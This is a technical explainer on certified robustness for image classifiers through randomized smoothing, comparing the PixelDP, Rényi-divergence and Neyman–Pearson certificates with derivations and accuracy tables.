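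In the panda example, with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the best choice is ε ≈ 0.94, with γ ≈ 0.069. This gives a radius of 0.195, less than a third of the 0.64 that the 2019 formula gives for the same votes.

Some of this loss comes from the robustness condition, which separately bounds how far the top class's probability can fall and how far the runner-up's can rise. With two classes, the second bound is enough, because the prediction stays "panda" as long as the probability of "gibbon" stays below one half. Requiring only e^ε p_B + γ < ½ raises the certified radius from 0.195 to 0.27 with the same noise and Gaussian mechanism.

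### Why the radius stops at 0.57σ

The table gives PixelDP's radius for two classes, as a multiple of σ.

| | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ε | 0.18 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Radius ÷ σ | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Beyond p_A = 0.99 the radius hardly grows. In the extreme case p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, the formula reduces to

R(ε) = σε / √(2 log(1.25(1 + e^ε))),

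which increases with ε. The Gaussian mechanism allows ε to go no higher than 1, and there

R = σ / √(2 log(1.25 × 3.718)) = σ / 1.753 = 0.57σ.

This cap comes from the proof of the Gaussian mechanism, which assumes ε ≤ 1. It cannot reflect a real weakness of the smoothed classifier, because at p_A = 1 no perturbation of any length can change the vote. Ignoring the assumption would make the formula grow without bound, but would not give valid certificates, because the mechanism's formula for σ is false when ε is large enough. Removing the cap requires a more exact analysis of the privacy that Gaussian noise provides.

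Because of the cap, PixelDP needs a σ of at least 1.75 to certify a radius of 1.0 for even one image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier had already fallen to 44% accuracy at σ = 1.00.

### Accuracy with and without a certificate

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on ImageNet, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The CIFAR networks were 28-layer wide residual networks, and the MNIST network had two convolutional layers. They built each network for a chosen attack size L, which set the noise level together with ε = 1 and γ = 0.05.

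The table shows how much this noise reduces accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 figures come from an early version of the paper and the ImageNet figures from the published one. The σ column assumes a sensitivity of 1, and the next column is 0.57 times σ.

| Attack size L | σ | Largest radius under the cap | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | none | 95.5% | 77.5% |
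| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 93.3% | not tested |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 88.1% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 75.9% | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.45 | 51.4% | 37.7% |

The published version has a lower CIFAR-10 figure for the noisiest network, 44.3%. As with Random Self-Ensemble, training with the noise was essential. A CIFAR-10 network given noise only at test time scored 10%, no better than guessing.

Certified accuracy depends on the radius as well as the noise. On CIFAR-10, the network built for L = 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.03. The L = 0.1 network did better between 0.03 and 0.11, and the L = 0.3 network did better than both above 0.11. At a radius of 0.05, the L = 0.1 network certified 74% of the test images and classified 96.6% of those correctly, for a certified accuracy of about 71%. A perturbation of length 0.05 could change a single colour value by about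 13 steps out of 255.

The certified predictions were correct more often than the network's predictions overall, because an image passes the test only if one class is well ahead. An application that can decline to answer could therefore use the certificate as a filter, even if nobody is attacking it.

The MNIST results show the effect of the cap. With L = 0.1, certified accuracy was still 97.2% at a radius of 0.14 and then dropped to zero. It dropped because the formula cannot certify a larger radius at that noise level, as the third column of the table shows, not because the network suddenly becomes fragile on nearly every digit.

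CIFAR-100 was harder. With the noise after the first layer, the L = 0.1 network reached 66.4% accuracy on clean images but certified none of them at a radius of 0.1. Adding the noise to the image instead lowered clean accuracy to 57.3% and raised certified accuracy at 0.1 to 35%.

### Against adversarial training

Lecuyer and colleagues compared a PixelDP network built for L = 0.1 with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Madry's group, which had withstood the attacks that broke other defences. Under attacks limited in L2 norm, PixelDP was about as accurate overall and slightly more accurate up to a norm of 0.82. When it classified only the images it could certify at a radius of 0.05, it was 9 to 21 points more accurate than Madry's network over the same range, but it classified only 55% to 73% of the images.

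The comparison favours PixelDP in two ways. Madry's group had trained their network against L∞ attacks, which limit the largest change to any single colour value, rather than L2 attacks, and only PixelDP could skip hard images. Under L∞ attacks, Madry's network did better. With changes of up to 0.01 per colour value, PixelDP kept 69% accuracy, 8 points less than Madry's network, and at 0.06 it fell to 0% while Madry's kept 22%. The claim in the paper's introduction that PixelDP is as effective as the best empirical defence therefore holds only for L2 attacks, which it was designed for.

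Accuracy under attack is an empirical figure even for a certified network. The cap limits this PixelDP network to certified radii of about 0.14, so its measured accuracy against attacks of length 0.82 is reliable only if the attacks are strong. In an early result on CIFAR-100, the PixelDP network kept more than 35% accuracy against perturbations of length 10, far longer than those that had reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. This surprised Lecuyer and colleagues, who tried stronger versions of the attack and got the same outcome. Accuracy that survives such large perturbations usually means that the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

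For the published version they switched to a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to the noise. They also tried a multi-step gradient attack, which averaged 15 draws per step and started from 15 random points, but it was slightly weaker. Following the advice of Athalye and colleagues, they checked that their attack beat random search and that many steps worked better than one. The certificates don't depend on these checks, which concern only the empirical figures.

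### Against an earlier certified defence

Lecuyer and colleagues compared PixelDP with RobustOpt, their name for an earlier certified defence by Wong and Kolter. RobustOpt computes an outer bound on the outputs a network can produce when the input moves within a given region, and trains the network to make every output within that bound give the correct class. It has to track the perturbation through every layer, which had limited it to small networks. PixelDP could use a large residual network on SVHN, which made it more accurate than RobustOpt under L∞ attacks of up to 0.015 per colour value. RobustOpt was more accurate under larger changes.

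PixelDP was far behind RobustOpt on certified accuracy in the L∞ norm. RobustOpt certified 59.3% of SVHN images against changes of up to 0.01 in every colour value. An SVHN image has 3,072 colour values, so an L2 certificate needs a radius of 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55 to cover all such changes. PixelDP's L = 0.1 network had a similar certified accuracy only at a radius of 0.1. On MNIST, RobustOpt certified 91.6% of images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which would require an L2 radius of 2.8, while PixelDP certified 91.6% at a radius of 0.19.

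The conversion puts PixelDP at a disadvantage, because an L2 ball of radius 2.8 contains many perturbations that RobustOpt does not certify against, such as a large change to a few pixels. Lecuyer and colleagues considered it difficult to compare defenses through such crude conversions in either direction, and they concluded that defending against L∞ attacks would require a different noise mechanism.

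## A larger radius from Rényi divergence, September 2018

PixelDP cannot certify a radius above 0.57σ, however consistent the votes are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*, kept the vote over Gaussian noise but measured the difference between the two noise distributions with Rényi divergence. Their radius has no upper limit, and in the panda example it is 0.52, compared with 0.195 for PixelDP and 0.64 for the 2019 formula.

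Their proof first computes the divergence between two Gaussian distributions whose centers are a distance ‖δ‖ apart. It then shows that applying f to samples from both distributions cannot increase this divergence, and that the most frequent class can change only if the class frequencies diverge by at least a certain amount. If δ is too short to produce that much divergence, the prediction stays the same.

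### Rényi divergence

Let p₁, p₂, … be the probabilities of the classes under noise centred at x, and q₁, q₂, … their probabilities under noise centred at x + δ. The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, is

D_α(q‖p) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ)^α.

The sum is the average, under p, of the likelihood ratio qᵢ/pᵢ raised to the power α. If the two distributions are equal, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. If they differ, the ratios still average 1, but raising them to a power above 1 increases the average, because the large ratios grow more than the small ones shrink. For continuous distributions, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum.

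Suppose the vote moves from 90% "panda" and 10% "gibbon" to an even split. The ratios are 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. With α = 2, the average of their squares is 0.9 × 0.309 + 0.1 × 25 = 2.78, and the divergence is log 2.78 = 1.02.

A higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that the divergence never decreases as α rises. As α approaches 1, it becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(qᵢ/pᵢ) under q, which is 0.51 in this example. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, here log 5 = 1.61. Differential privacy with γ = 0 requires that logarithm to be at most ε, which Gaussian noise cannot satisfy. But the Rényi divergence for Gaussian noise is finite at every finite order, so a bound based on it needs no γ.

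### From the noise to the votes

As in the analysis of PixelDP, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two clouds is normally distributed with standard deviation ‖δ‖/σ. Its mean is now −‖δ‖²/(2σ²), because this ratio has the density of the shifted cloud on top. If a quantity L is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, the average of e^(αL) is e^(αm + α²s²/2). The average of the ratio to the power α is therefore

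exp(α(α − 1)‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the divergence between the clouds:

D_α = α‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

The number of pixels does not appear in the divergence between the two Gaussians. Divergence adds across independent coordinates, and the directions perpendicular to δ contribute nothing because the two Gaussians are identical along them.

Next, f turns each cloud into a list of class frequencies. The data processing inequality states that this cannot increase the divergence. To see why, consider all the points that f labels "panda". The ratio of the two "panda" frequencies is the average, under the original cloud, of the likelihood ratios at those points. Since t^α is a convex function of t, the average of the ratios' powers is at least the power of their average. Replacing the individual ratios in a class by one average ratio therefore lowers the sum or leaves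 it unchanged. The inequality also holds if f is random, and it does the same work here as post-processing does in PixelDP. It follows that

D_α(q‖p) ≤ α‖δ‖²/(2σ²),

where p and q are again the class frequencies at x and x + δ.

### The cheapest way to change the winner

We still need to find the smallest divergence D_α(q‖p) for which the top class no longer wins. Number the classes so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …, and consider any q in which another class is at least as probable as class 1. Moving q back towards p can only reduce the divergence, because the sum is convex in q and smallest at q = p. The two classes tie at some point along the way, so the divergence is smallest at a q where class 1 ties with another class.

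Changing the top class takes the least divergence when the runner-up replaces it. Li and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. If q gives a higher probability to the less likely of two classes, swapping the two values lowers the sum, because adding probability to a class raises the sum less when the class was already likely. The probabilities of the other classes should all change by the same factor, because unequal factors would raise the sum.

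Now only the height t of the tie is unknown. Let r = 1 − p₁ − p₂ be the share of all the other classes, and let

M = (½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

M is a kind of average of p₁ and p₂ that leans towards the smaller one. It is the harmonic mean when α = 2 and approaches the geometric mean as α approaches 1. In terms of M, the sum inside the divergence becomes

(2t)^α (2M)^(1−α) + (1 − 2t)^α r^(1−α).

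This is smallest when 2t and 1 − 2t stand in the same proportion as 2M and r, which means t = M/(r + 2M). The sum is then (r + 2M)^(1−α), and the divergence is

−log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M).

Any change of winner requires at least this much divergence, which is Lemma 1 of Li and colleagues. Their first version prints the tied value as M, without dividing by r + 2M, but the lemma is correct. With two classes, r is 0 and t is ½, so the change with the least divergence is the even split, and the lemma gives the 1.02 computed above.

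### The radius

The answer cannot change as long as α‖δ‖²/(2σ²) is below this minimum cost. Solving for ‖δ‖ and choosing the best order gives

R = σ √( sup −(2/α) log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M) ),

where the supremum runs over all α > 1 and M is the same average, now of p_A and p_B.

Take p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 1. With α = 2, the harmonic mean is 0.18, so the radius is √(−log 0.36) = 1.011. As α approaches 1, M approaches the geometric mean, 0.3, and the radius approaches √(−2 log 0.6), which is also 1.011. The two values always agree when there are only two classes, since both equal √(−log(4p_A p_B)). The maximum lies between them. With α = 1.5, M is 0.225 and the radius is

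√(−(2/1.5) log 0.45) = 1.032.

The table gives the best order and the resulting radius for two classes.

| | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best α | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.40 | 1.35 | any |
| Radius ÷ σ | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 | 2.58 | infinite |

At p_A = 0.999 the radius is 4.5 times PixelDP's, and it keeps growing as p_A approaches 1. It also grows when the votes against the top class are spread over many classes. With σ = 0.5, if the 10% that went to "gibbon" is instead split so that no class gets more than 1%, the radius rises from 0.52 to 0.81.

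Li and colleagues claim that their radius is always larger than PixelDP's, but they support the claim with simulations, not a proof. They set σ = 1, tried many pairs of p_A and p_B that summed to at least 0.2, and searched for the ε and γ that gave PixelDP its largest radius for each pair. Their own radius was larger for every pair they tried.

The appendix of Cohen and colleagues' paper gives a different formula for the bound, with the exponent 1 − α in place of 1/(1 − α) and the ½ outside the power. With α = 2, that formula gives 1.55 for the example above, which must be wrong because no valid certificate there exceeds 1.28. The appendix also swaps the two distributions in the lemma. The order doesn't matter for the two Gaussians, but it does for the votes. With α = 2, the divergence of the even split from the 90–10 vote is 1.02, while the divergence of the 90–10 vote from the even split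 is 0.49.

### Where the bound loses

The radius of 1.03 is about four-fifths of the 1.28 that the 2019 theorem certifies. With two classes, all of this loss comes from the data processing inequality. Lemma 1 adds none, because an even split has exactly the divergence that the lemma states.

If a classifier f returns "panda" on a half-space containing 90% of the noise, and the boundary is perpendicular to δ, moving the noise 1.28σ towards the boundary brings the vote to a tie. The divergence of order 2 between the original and shifted noise clouds is 1.28² = 1.64, but the divergence between the two votes is only 1.02. The other 0.62 comes from how the clouds differ among points that f puts in the same class, which doesn't affect the vote. The certificate is derived as if all of the divergence between the clouds could change the vote, so its radius is smaller than 1.28σ.

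No classifier can satisfy that assumption. The data processing inequality is an equality only if the likelihood ratio is constant within each class, and for two shifted Gaussians the ratio takes every positive value. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that dividing the space into finer and finer cells recovers the full divergence, but a two-class classifier provides only two cells. The Rényi bound therefore allows an even split at a distance of 1.03σ, which no f can produce. At that distance, "panda" still gets 60% of the vote in the true worst case.

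The divergence reduces all the likelihood ratios to a single average and discards how they are distributed. Choosing the best α only partly makes up for this. In the example, it raises the radius from 1.011 to 1.032, an increase much smaller than the remaining gap.

### Stability training

Because the bound makes no assumption about f, any training method that makes f more reliable under Gaussian noise also enlarges the certified radius. Li and colleagues point out that certified defences can therefore use methods from earlier work on noisy images. They adopted one such method, stability training, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2016 to keep networks accurate on slightly degraded images.

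PixelDP trains on noisy images with their correct labels. Stability training instead applies the usual loss to the clean image and adds a penalty if the network's output changes under noise:

loss = L₀(x) + λ × (−Σ Pⱼ(x) log Pⱼ(x′)).

L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, x′ is x with Gaussian noise added, Pⱼ is the probability that the network gives class j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the network's outputs on the clean and noisy images, so only L₀ uses the label. If the network gives "panda" 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the noisy one, the penalty is 0.55. If it gives 0.9 on both, the penalty is 0.33. The penalty is zero only when the network is certain of the same class both times, so training with it encourages confidence as well as agreement.

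Each training image passes through the network twice, which doubles the training time but still costs far less than multi-step adversarial training.

### Certified accuracy

Li and colleagues tested two networks with the architectures that Madry's group had used for adversarial training. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The CIFAR-10 network was a wide residual network. The team computed each radius from the endpoints of 95% confidence intervals for p_A and p_B. This allows an error on roughly one image in twenty, while Cohen and colleagues later allowed one in a thousand.

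On MNIST with σ = 0.4, at least 50% of the test digits were classified correctly and certified against perturbations shorter than 0.8. PixelDP can certify a radius of at most 0.23 at that noise level, so it could not have certified 0.8 for any digit. The network's predictions on these digits must also have been very consistent under noise, because 0.8 is 2σ, and with two classes the Rényi bound reaches 2σ only if p_A is above 99%. The 2019 formula reaches it at 97.7%. On both datasets, more noise extended the certificates to larger radii but lowered accuracy at small ones, as it did for PixelDP.

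The paper's algorithm estimates the frequencies from n noisy copies, and the paper notes that n = 1 is enough for a user who wants the classification but not the radius. This is wrong if the user wants the robust classification, because the guarantee does not cover a single draw.

### The attack in the title

The first half of the 2018 paper is about attacking adversarially trained networks. Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes the loss nearly flat around each training image, so the gradient is close to zero and of little use to an attacker. When the gradient vanishes, a small step v changes the loss by about ½ vᵀHv, where H is now the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. The best step is in the direction where the loss curves upwards most steeply.

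Computing that direction exactly takes too much computation for an image, so Li and colleagues approximate it by averaging the gradient over many randomly chosen nearby points. Around a flat spot, the gradient at each of these points is roughly H times the random step. The result is the average gradient under Gaussian noise, which, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, Athalye and colleagues also used against randomised defences. The term "second-order" therefore describes the motivation better than the computation.

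The attack reduced the accuracy of Madry's MNIST network, which was trained against L∞ attacks, to below that of an ordinary network under a standard gradient attack. It had less effect on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy of Madry's network at an L2 norm of 0.39 fell only from 69% to 63%. A network trained against the new L2 attack withstood it but became vulnerable to L∞ attacks. Li and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may overfit to the norm used in training, and gave this as one reason for a certificate.

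Under this attack, the networks with stability training and noise were more accurate than Madry's on both datasets, and more accurate than PixelDP on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network used σ = 0.2 in training and testing, while the CIFAR-10 network used 0.39 in training and half that in testing. Both used a penalty weight of 1. The attack already averages over Gaussian noise, so a misleading gradient is unlikely to explain the results. The Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, was added later and also had little effect. It was included only as a sanity check, because such attacks were known to do poorly against randomised models.

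Measured accuracy was well above certified accuracy, and Li and colleagues offered three possible reasons. The bound might be loose, the attacks might be too weak, or the L2 norm might be the problem, since a large, visible change to a few pixels can alter the class while having a small norm. Within five months, a better analysis showed that the bound was loose, but it enlarged the radius by about a quarter, which could close only part of the gap.

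### Publication after the tight bound

The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019 without the attack and under a new title, *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019). This version adds a similar certificate in the L1 norm, based on Laplace noise. It also adds ImageNet results, but only as a plotted curve, without accuracies or a noise level in the text. The abstract describes the method as scalable and competitive with the best provable defences.

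By then the result of Cohen and colleagues had been public for ten months. In its meta-review, NeurIPS (2019) judged the paper's novelty as if that result did not exist, but told the authors to cite and discuss it. In the published reviews, one reviewer changed their score after agreeing to judge novelty this way.

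## The Neyman–Pearson certificate, February 2019

PixelDP and the Rényi bound both measure how much the noise distributions centred at x and x + δ differ, then work out how much a difference of that size could change the vote. Cohen and colleagues skipped that measurement. They considered every base classifier that returns the top class with probability at least p_A on noise centred at x, and looked for the one that returns it least often on noise centred at x + δ. If the top class still wins the vote at x + δ with that classifier, it wins with all the others, including the network in use.

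The search for the worst classifier covers every possible function. Neyman and Pearson solved an equivalent problem in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933). Their result implies that the worst classifier has a single flat boundary, and the certified radius follows from it in a few lines.

### Telling two distributions apart

Suppose someone draws a number from one of two known normal distributions, both with standard deviation 1, and we have to decide which. The first, called the null distribution, has mean 0, and the second, called the alternative, has mean 1. A test is a rule for deciding, defined by the set of numbers for which we answer "alternative".

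A test can give a false alarm, choosing the alternative when the number came from the null distribution, or it can miss the alternative when it is true. The two distributions overlap, so no test avoids both errors. Neyman and Pearson's solution was to fix the false-alarm rate at a tolerable level and then look for the test with the most power, the probability of choosing the alternative when it is true.

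Tests with the same false-alarm rate can differ greatly in power:

| The test answers "alternative" for numbers | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| above 1.28 | 10% | 39% |
| below −1.645 or above 1.645 | 10% | 26% |
| between −0.13 and 0.13 | 10% | 6% |
| below −1.28 | 10% | 1% |

The robustness problem has the same structure, although nobody has to guess where a noisy image came from:

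| Hypothesis testing | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|
| Null distribution | Noise centred at x |
| Alternative distribution | Noise centred at x + δ |
| Set where the test answers "alternative" | Set where f returns "gibbon" |
| False-alarm rate | Probability of "gibbon" at x |
| Power | Probability of "gibbon" at x + δ |
| Most powerful test | Base classifier that gives "gibbon" the most votes at x + δ |

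In the panda example with p_A = 0.9, σ = 1 and a perturbation δ of length 1, the four tests become four base classifiers if we measure position along the direction of δ, starting from x. Each returns "gibbon" on 10% of the noisy copies of x. At x + δ, the share of "gibbon" is 39%, 26%, 6% and 1% for the four classifiers, so "panda" keeps at least 61% with all of them. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no base classifier with p_A = 0.9 at x can have a "panda" share below 61% at x + δ.

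### The lemma and its proof

Let μ₀(u) and μ₁(u) be the densities of the original and shifted noise at a point u. The likelihood ratio at u is μ₁(u)/μ₀(u).

To build the worst classifier, we have to give "panda" 90% of the original cloud and as little of the shifted cloud as possible. The likelihood ratio at a point is the amount of shifted-cloud probability we add there per unit of original-cloud probability. We should therefore start with the points where the ratio is lowest and continue upwards until "panda" has 90% of the original cloud.

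The lemma confirms that this is the best strategy. Let S be the set of points where the likelihood ratio is at most some threshold t, and let P₀(S) and P₁(S) be its probabilities under the original and shifted noise. Let h(u) be the probability that f returns "panda" at u, which is always 0 or 1 if f is not random. The probabilities of "panda" at x and x + δ are then ∫hμ₀ and ∫hμ₁. The lemma states:

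if ∫hμ₀ ≥ P₀(S), then ∫hμ₁ ≥ P₁(S).

For the proof, compare f with the classifier that returns "panda" exactly on S. The two differ where f returns "panda" outside S, and where it fails to return "panda" inside S:

∫hμ₁ − P₁(S) = ∫_(outside S) hμ₁ − ∫_(inside S) (1 − h)μ₁.

Outside S, μ₁ is greater than tμ₀, so replacing μ₁ by tμ₀ can only lower the first integral. Inside S, μ₁ is at most tμ₀, so the same replacement can only raise the second integral, which carries a minus sign. Both replacements lower the right-hand side or leave it unchanged, and therefore

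∫hμ₁ − P₁(S) ≥ t × [∫_(outside S) hμ₀ − ∫_(inside S) (1 − h)μ₀].

The bracket equals ∫hμ₀ − P₀(S), the same comparison under the original noise. This is at least 0 by assumption, which completes the proof.

In the second test in the table above, the classifier returns "panda" between −1.645 and 1.645 along δ, whereas S contains everything below 1.28. Switching from S to this "panda" region exchanges the points below −1.645 for those between 1.28 and 1.645. Each of these two pieces holds 5% of the original cloud. In the shifted cloud, the removed piece holds only 0.4% and the added piece holds 13%, so the "panda" region contains 74% of the shifted cloud, while S contains 61%.

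We also need an upper bound for the runner-up class. Let S′ be the set of points where the likelihood ratio is at least t. If a class has probability at most P₀(S′) at x, then it has probability at most P₁(S′) at x + δ. The proof is the same with the inequalities reversed. This upper bound is the form of the lemma that statisticians know, often called the fundamental lemma of mathematical statistics, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman-Pearson lemma*.

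Neyman and Pearson first used the calculus of variations to show that the likelihood ratio must be constant along the boundary of the best region. They then proved that this condition is sufficient by comparing the non-overlapping parts of two regions, much as above. They considered only fixed regions with equal false-alarm rates. Cohen and colleagues' restatement also covers random classifiers and requires only an inequality between the probabilities at x.

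The proof does not require Gaussian noise, and *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that the argument can be adapted to other distributions. Applying it directly, however, requires a threshold t that gives S a probability of exactly p_A. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) ensures that one exists by requiring each value of the likelihood ratio to have probability zero. Gaussian noise meets this requirement, but uniform noise in a cube does not, because when the original and shifted cubes overlap, the ratio is 1 throughout the overlap and 0 in the rest of the original cube.

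Filling up from the lowest ratio still works for cubes. If the overlap is tiny, as with Cao and Gong's vote, a classifier can return "panda" only on the part of the original cube with ratio 0. "Panda" then gets at least 90% of the vote before the move and none afterwards.

### Why the boundary is flat

Now take two Gaussian clouds with the same σ. At the point x + z, the original density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²)). The shifted density is proportional to exp(−‖z − δ‖²/(2σ²)), because the same point lies at z − δ from the new centre. The constants in front are equal and cancel in the ratio:

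μ₁/μ₀ = exp((‖z‖² − ‖z − δ‖²)/(2σ²)).

Since ‖z − δ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·δ + ‖δ‖², the two ‖z‖² terms cancel as well, leaving

μ₁/μ₀ = exp((z·δ)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²)).

The ratio depends on the point's position only through z·δ, which is ‖δ‖ times the distance s from x to the point, measured along δ. Points with the same s have the same ratio and form a flat surface perpendicular to δ. The ratio increases with s, so the set where it is at most t is a half-space, the region on one side of such a surface.

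With σ = 1 and ‖δ‖ = 1, the ratio is exp(s − 0.5). It is 0.61 at x, 1 halfway between the two centres, and 2.18 at s = 1.28, the worst classifier's boundary in the panda example.

The 1933 paper already contained this geometry. Its first worked example tests which of two values the mean of a normal population has when the standard deviation is known. Neyman and Pearson treat a sample of n measurements as one point in n-dimensional space. A change in the mean moves every coordinate by the same amount, so the shift lies along the diagonal. They find that the best regions have flat boundaries perpendicular to this diagonal.

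If the standard deviation changes along with the mean, the squared terms no longer cancel, and the worst classifier's boundary becomes a sphere instead of a hyperplane. The formula for R therefore applies only when the noise has the same σ at x and at x + δ.

### The radius for two classes

The worst classifier returns "panda" on the half-space A where s ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Under the original noise, s is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Writing Z for a standard normal draw,

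P₀(A) = P(σZ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) = p_A,

as required. Moving the noise by δ adds ‖δ‖ to s and changes nothing else about it, so

P₁(A) = P(σZ + ‖δ‖ ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

By the lemma, the probability of "panda" at x + δ is at least this large for every f. In the example it is Φ(1.28 − 1) = Φ(0.28) = 0.61. With the same p_A and σ, other perturbations give:

| Length of δ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
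|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible probability of "panda" | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

With two classes, "panda" wins as long as its probability is above ½. Since Φ(0) = ½ and Φ is increasing, this holds when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > 0, or

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified radius in the example is 1.28, which covers a perturbation of length 1. Beyond 1.28, the half-space classifier's prediction changes, so no proof that uses only p_A can certify a larger radius.

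The half-space A is different for each δ because its boundary is perpendicular to δ. The proof therefore uses a separate worst-case classifier for each perturbation. The bound depends only on the length of δ, so it is the same in every direction.

### More than two classes

When several classes compete, "panda" can win with less than half the votes, so we also need to know how far another class can rise. Take "gibbon", whose probability at x is at most p_B. By the second version of the lemma, "gibbon" gains the most when it occupies the points with the highest likelihood ratios. These form the half-space B where s ≥ σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B), on the far side of x in the direction of the attack. By the symmetry of the normal distribution, Φ⁻¹(1 − p_B) = −Φ⁻¹(p_B), and hence

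P₀(B) = P(Z ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p_B)) = p_B

P₁(B) = P(Z ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p_B) − ‖δ‖/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

"Panda" is certain to stay ahead of "gibbon" if its lowest possible probability is above the highest possible probability of "gibbon":

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) > Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Because Φ is increasing, we can remove it from both sides. Collecting the terms in ‖δ‖ gives 2‖δ‖/σ < Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), and therefore

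‖δ‖ < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) = R.

The argument applies to every class other than "panda", since p_B is at least as large as the probability of each of them. This proves the theorem. With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose p_A = 0.6, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 1, so at least three other classes share the remaining 30%. After a perturbation of length 0.5, "panda" has at least Φ(0.25 − 0.5) = 0.40 of the vote, and no other class has more than Φ(−1.28 + 0.5) = 0.22. "Panda" may no longer have a majority, but it still has the largest share. The two bounds meet at a length of 0.77, where both are 0.30.

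PixelDP also bounded the fall of the top class and the rise of the runner-up separately, which made its certified radius smaller. Here, using separate bounds doesn't reduce the radius, because a single base classifier can have A as its "panda" region and B as its "gibbon" region.

### Dimension, randomness and ties

The dimension d disappears when the ‖z‖² terms cancel, as it did from the Rényi divergence. A real network may use all 150,528 colour values of an image, but the worst classifier uses only one number, the position along δ.

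Cohen and colleagues use this to make their point about image resolution exact. If the classifier for the larger image first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, its class probabilities at noise level 2σ equal those of the small-image classifier at σ, so R doubles. When all four pixels in each block change equally, the doubled radius covers the same change per pixel as before, since that change has twice the L2 norm in the larger image.

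The base classifier f may be discontinuous because the proof only integrates h over regions and never compares its values at neighbouring points. It may also be random because the proof only requires h to lie between 0 and 1. The randomness of f at a given point must not depend on which cloud the point came from, a condition that noise inside the network satisfies.

For the same reason, the theorem also covers averaged scores. For the network that gave "panda" 0.7 and "gibbon" 0.3 on every draw, using these scores as h raises the radius from PixelDP's 0.14σ to 0.52σ.

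The inequality ‖δ‖ < R is strict because the two classes may tie at ‖δ‖ = R, and Cohen and colleagues leave g undefined for ties. Slightly inside the radius, the winner is certain but may be hard to identify from a sample. An attacker who brings "panda" down to just over half of the vote can make the prediction procedure abstain on most attempts. Cohen and colleagues suggest a variant of the theorem that guarantees a lead of some fixed size, which follows from the same algebra. In the two-class example, "panda" is guaranteed at least 60% of the vote when Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖) ≥ 0.6, which holds for ‖δ‖ up to 1.03.

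A lower bound on p_A and an upper bound on p_B are enough because R rises with p_A and falls with p_B. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that the same is true of such certificates for other noise distributions. If f returns "panda" 93% of the time but we can only establish 90%, the certified radius for two classes and σ = 1 is 1.28 instead of 1.48, which is still valid. An upper bound on p_B is useful only if it is below 1 − p_A, since the other classes' probabilities sum to at most that. With p_A = 0.6, for example, a bound of 0.5 on p_B would give a radius of 0.13σ, while setting p_B = 0.4 gives 0.25σ.

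### One probability or two

Most implementations set p_B = 1 − p_A instead of estimating p_B. This treats all the other classes as a single class and can make the radius much smaller. The table gives R as a multiple of σ.

| Top-class probability | p_B = 1 − p_A | p_B = 0.1 | p_B = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_A = 0.4 | none | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| p_A = 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| p_A = 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.80 |

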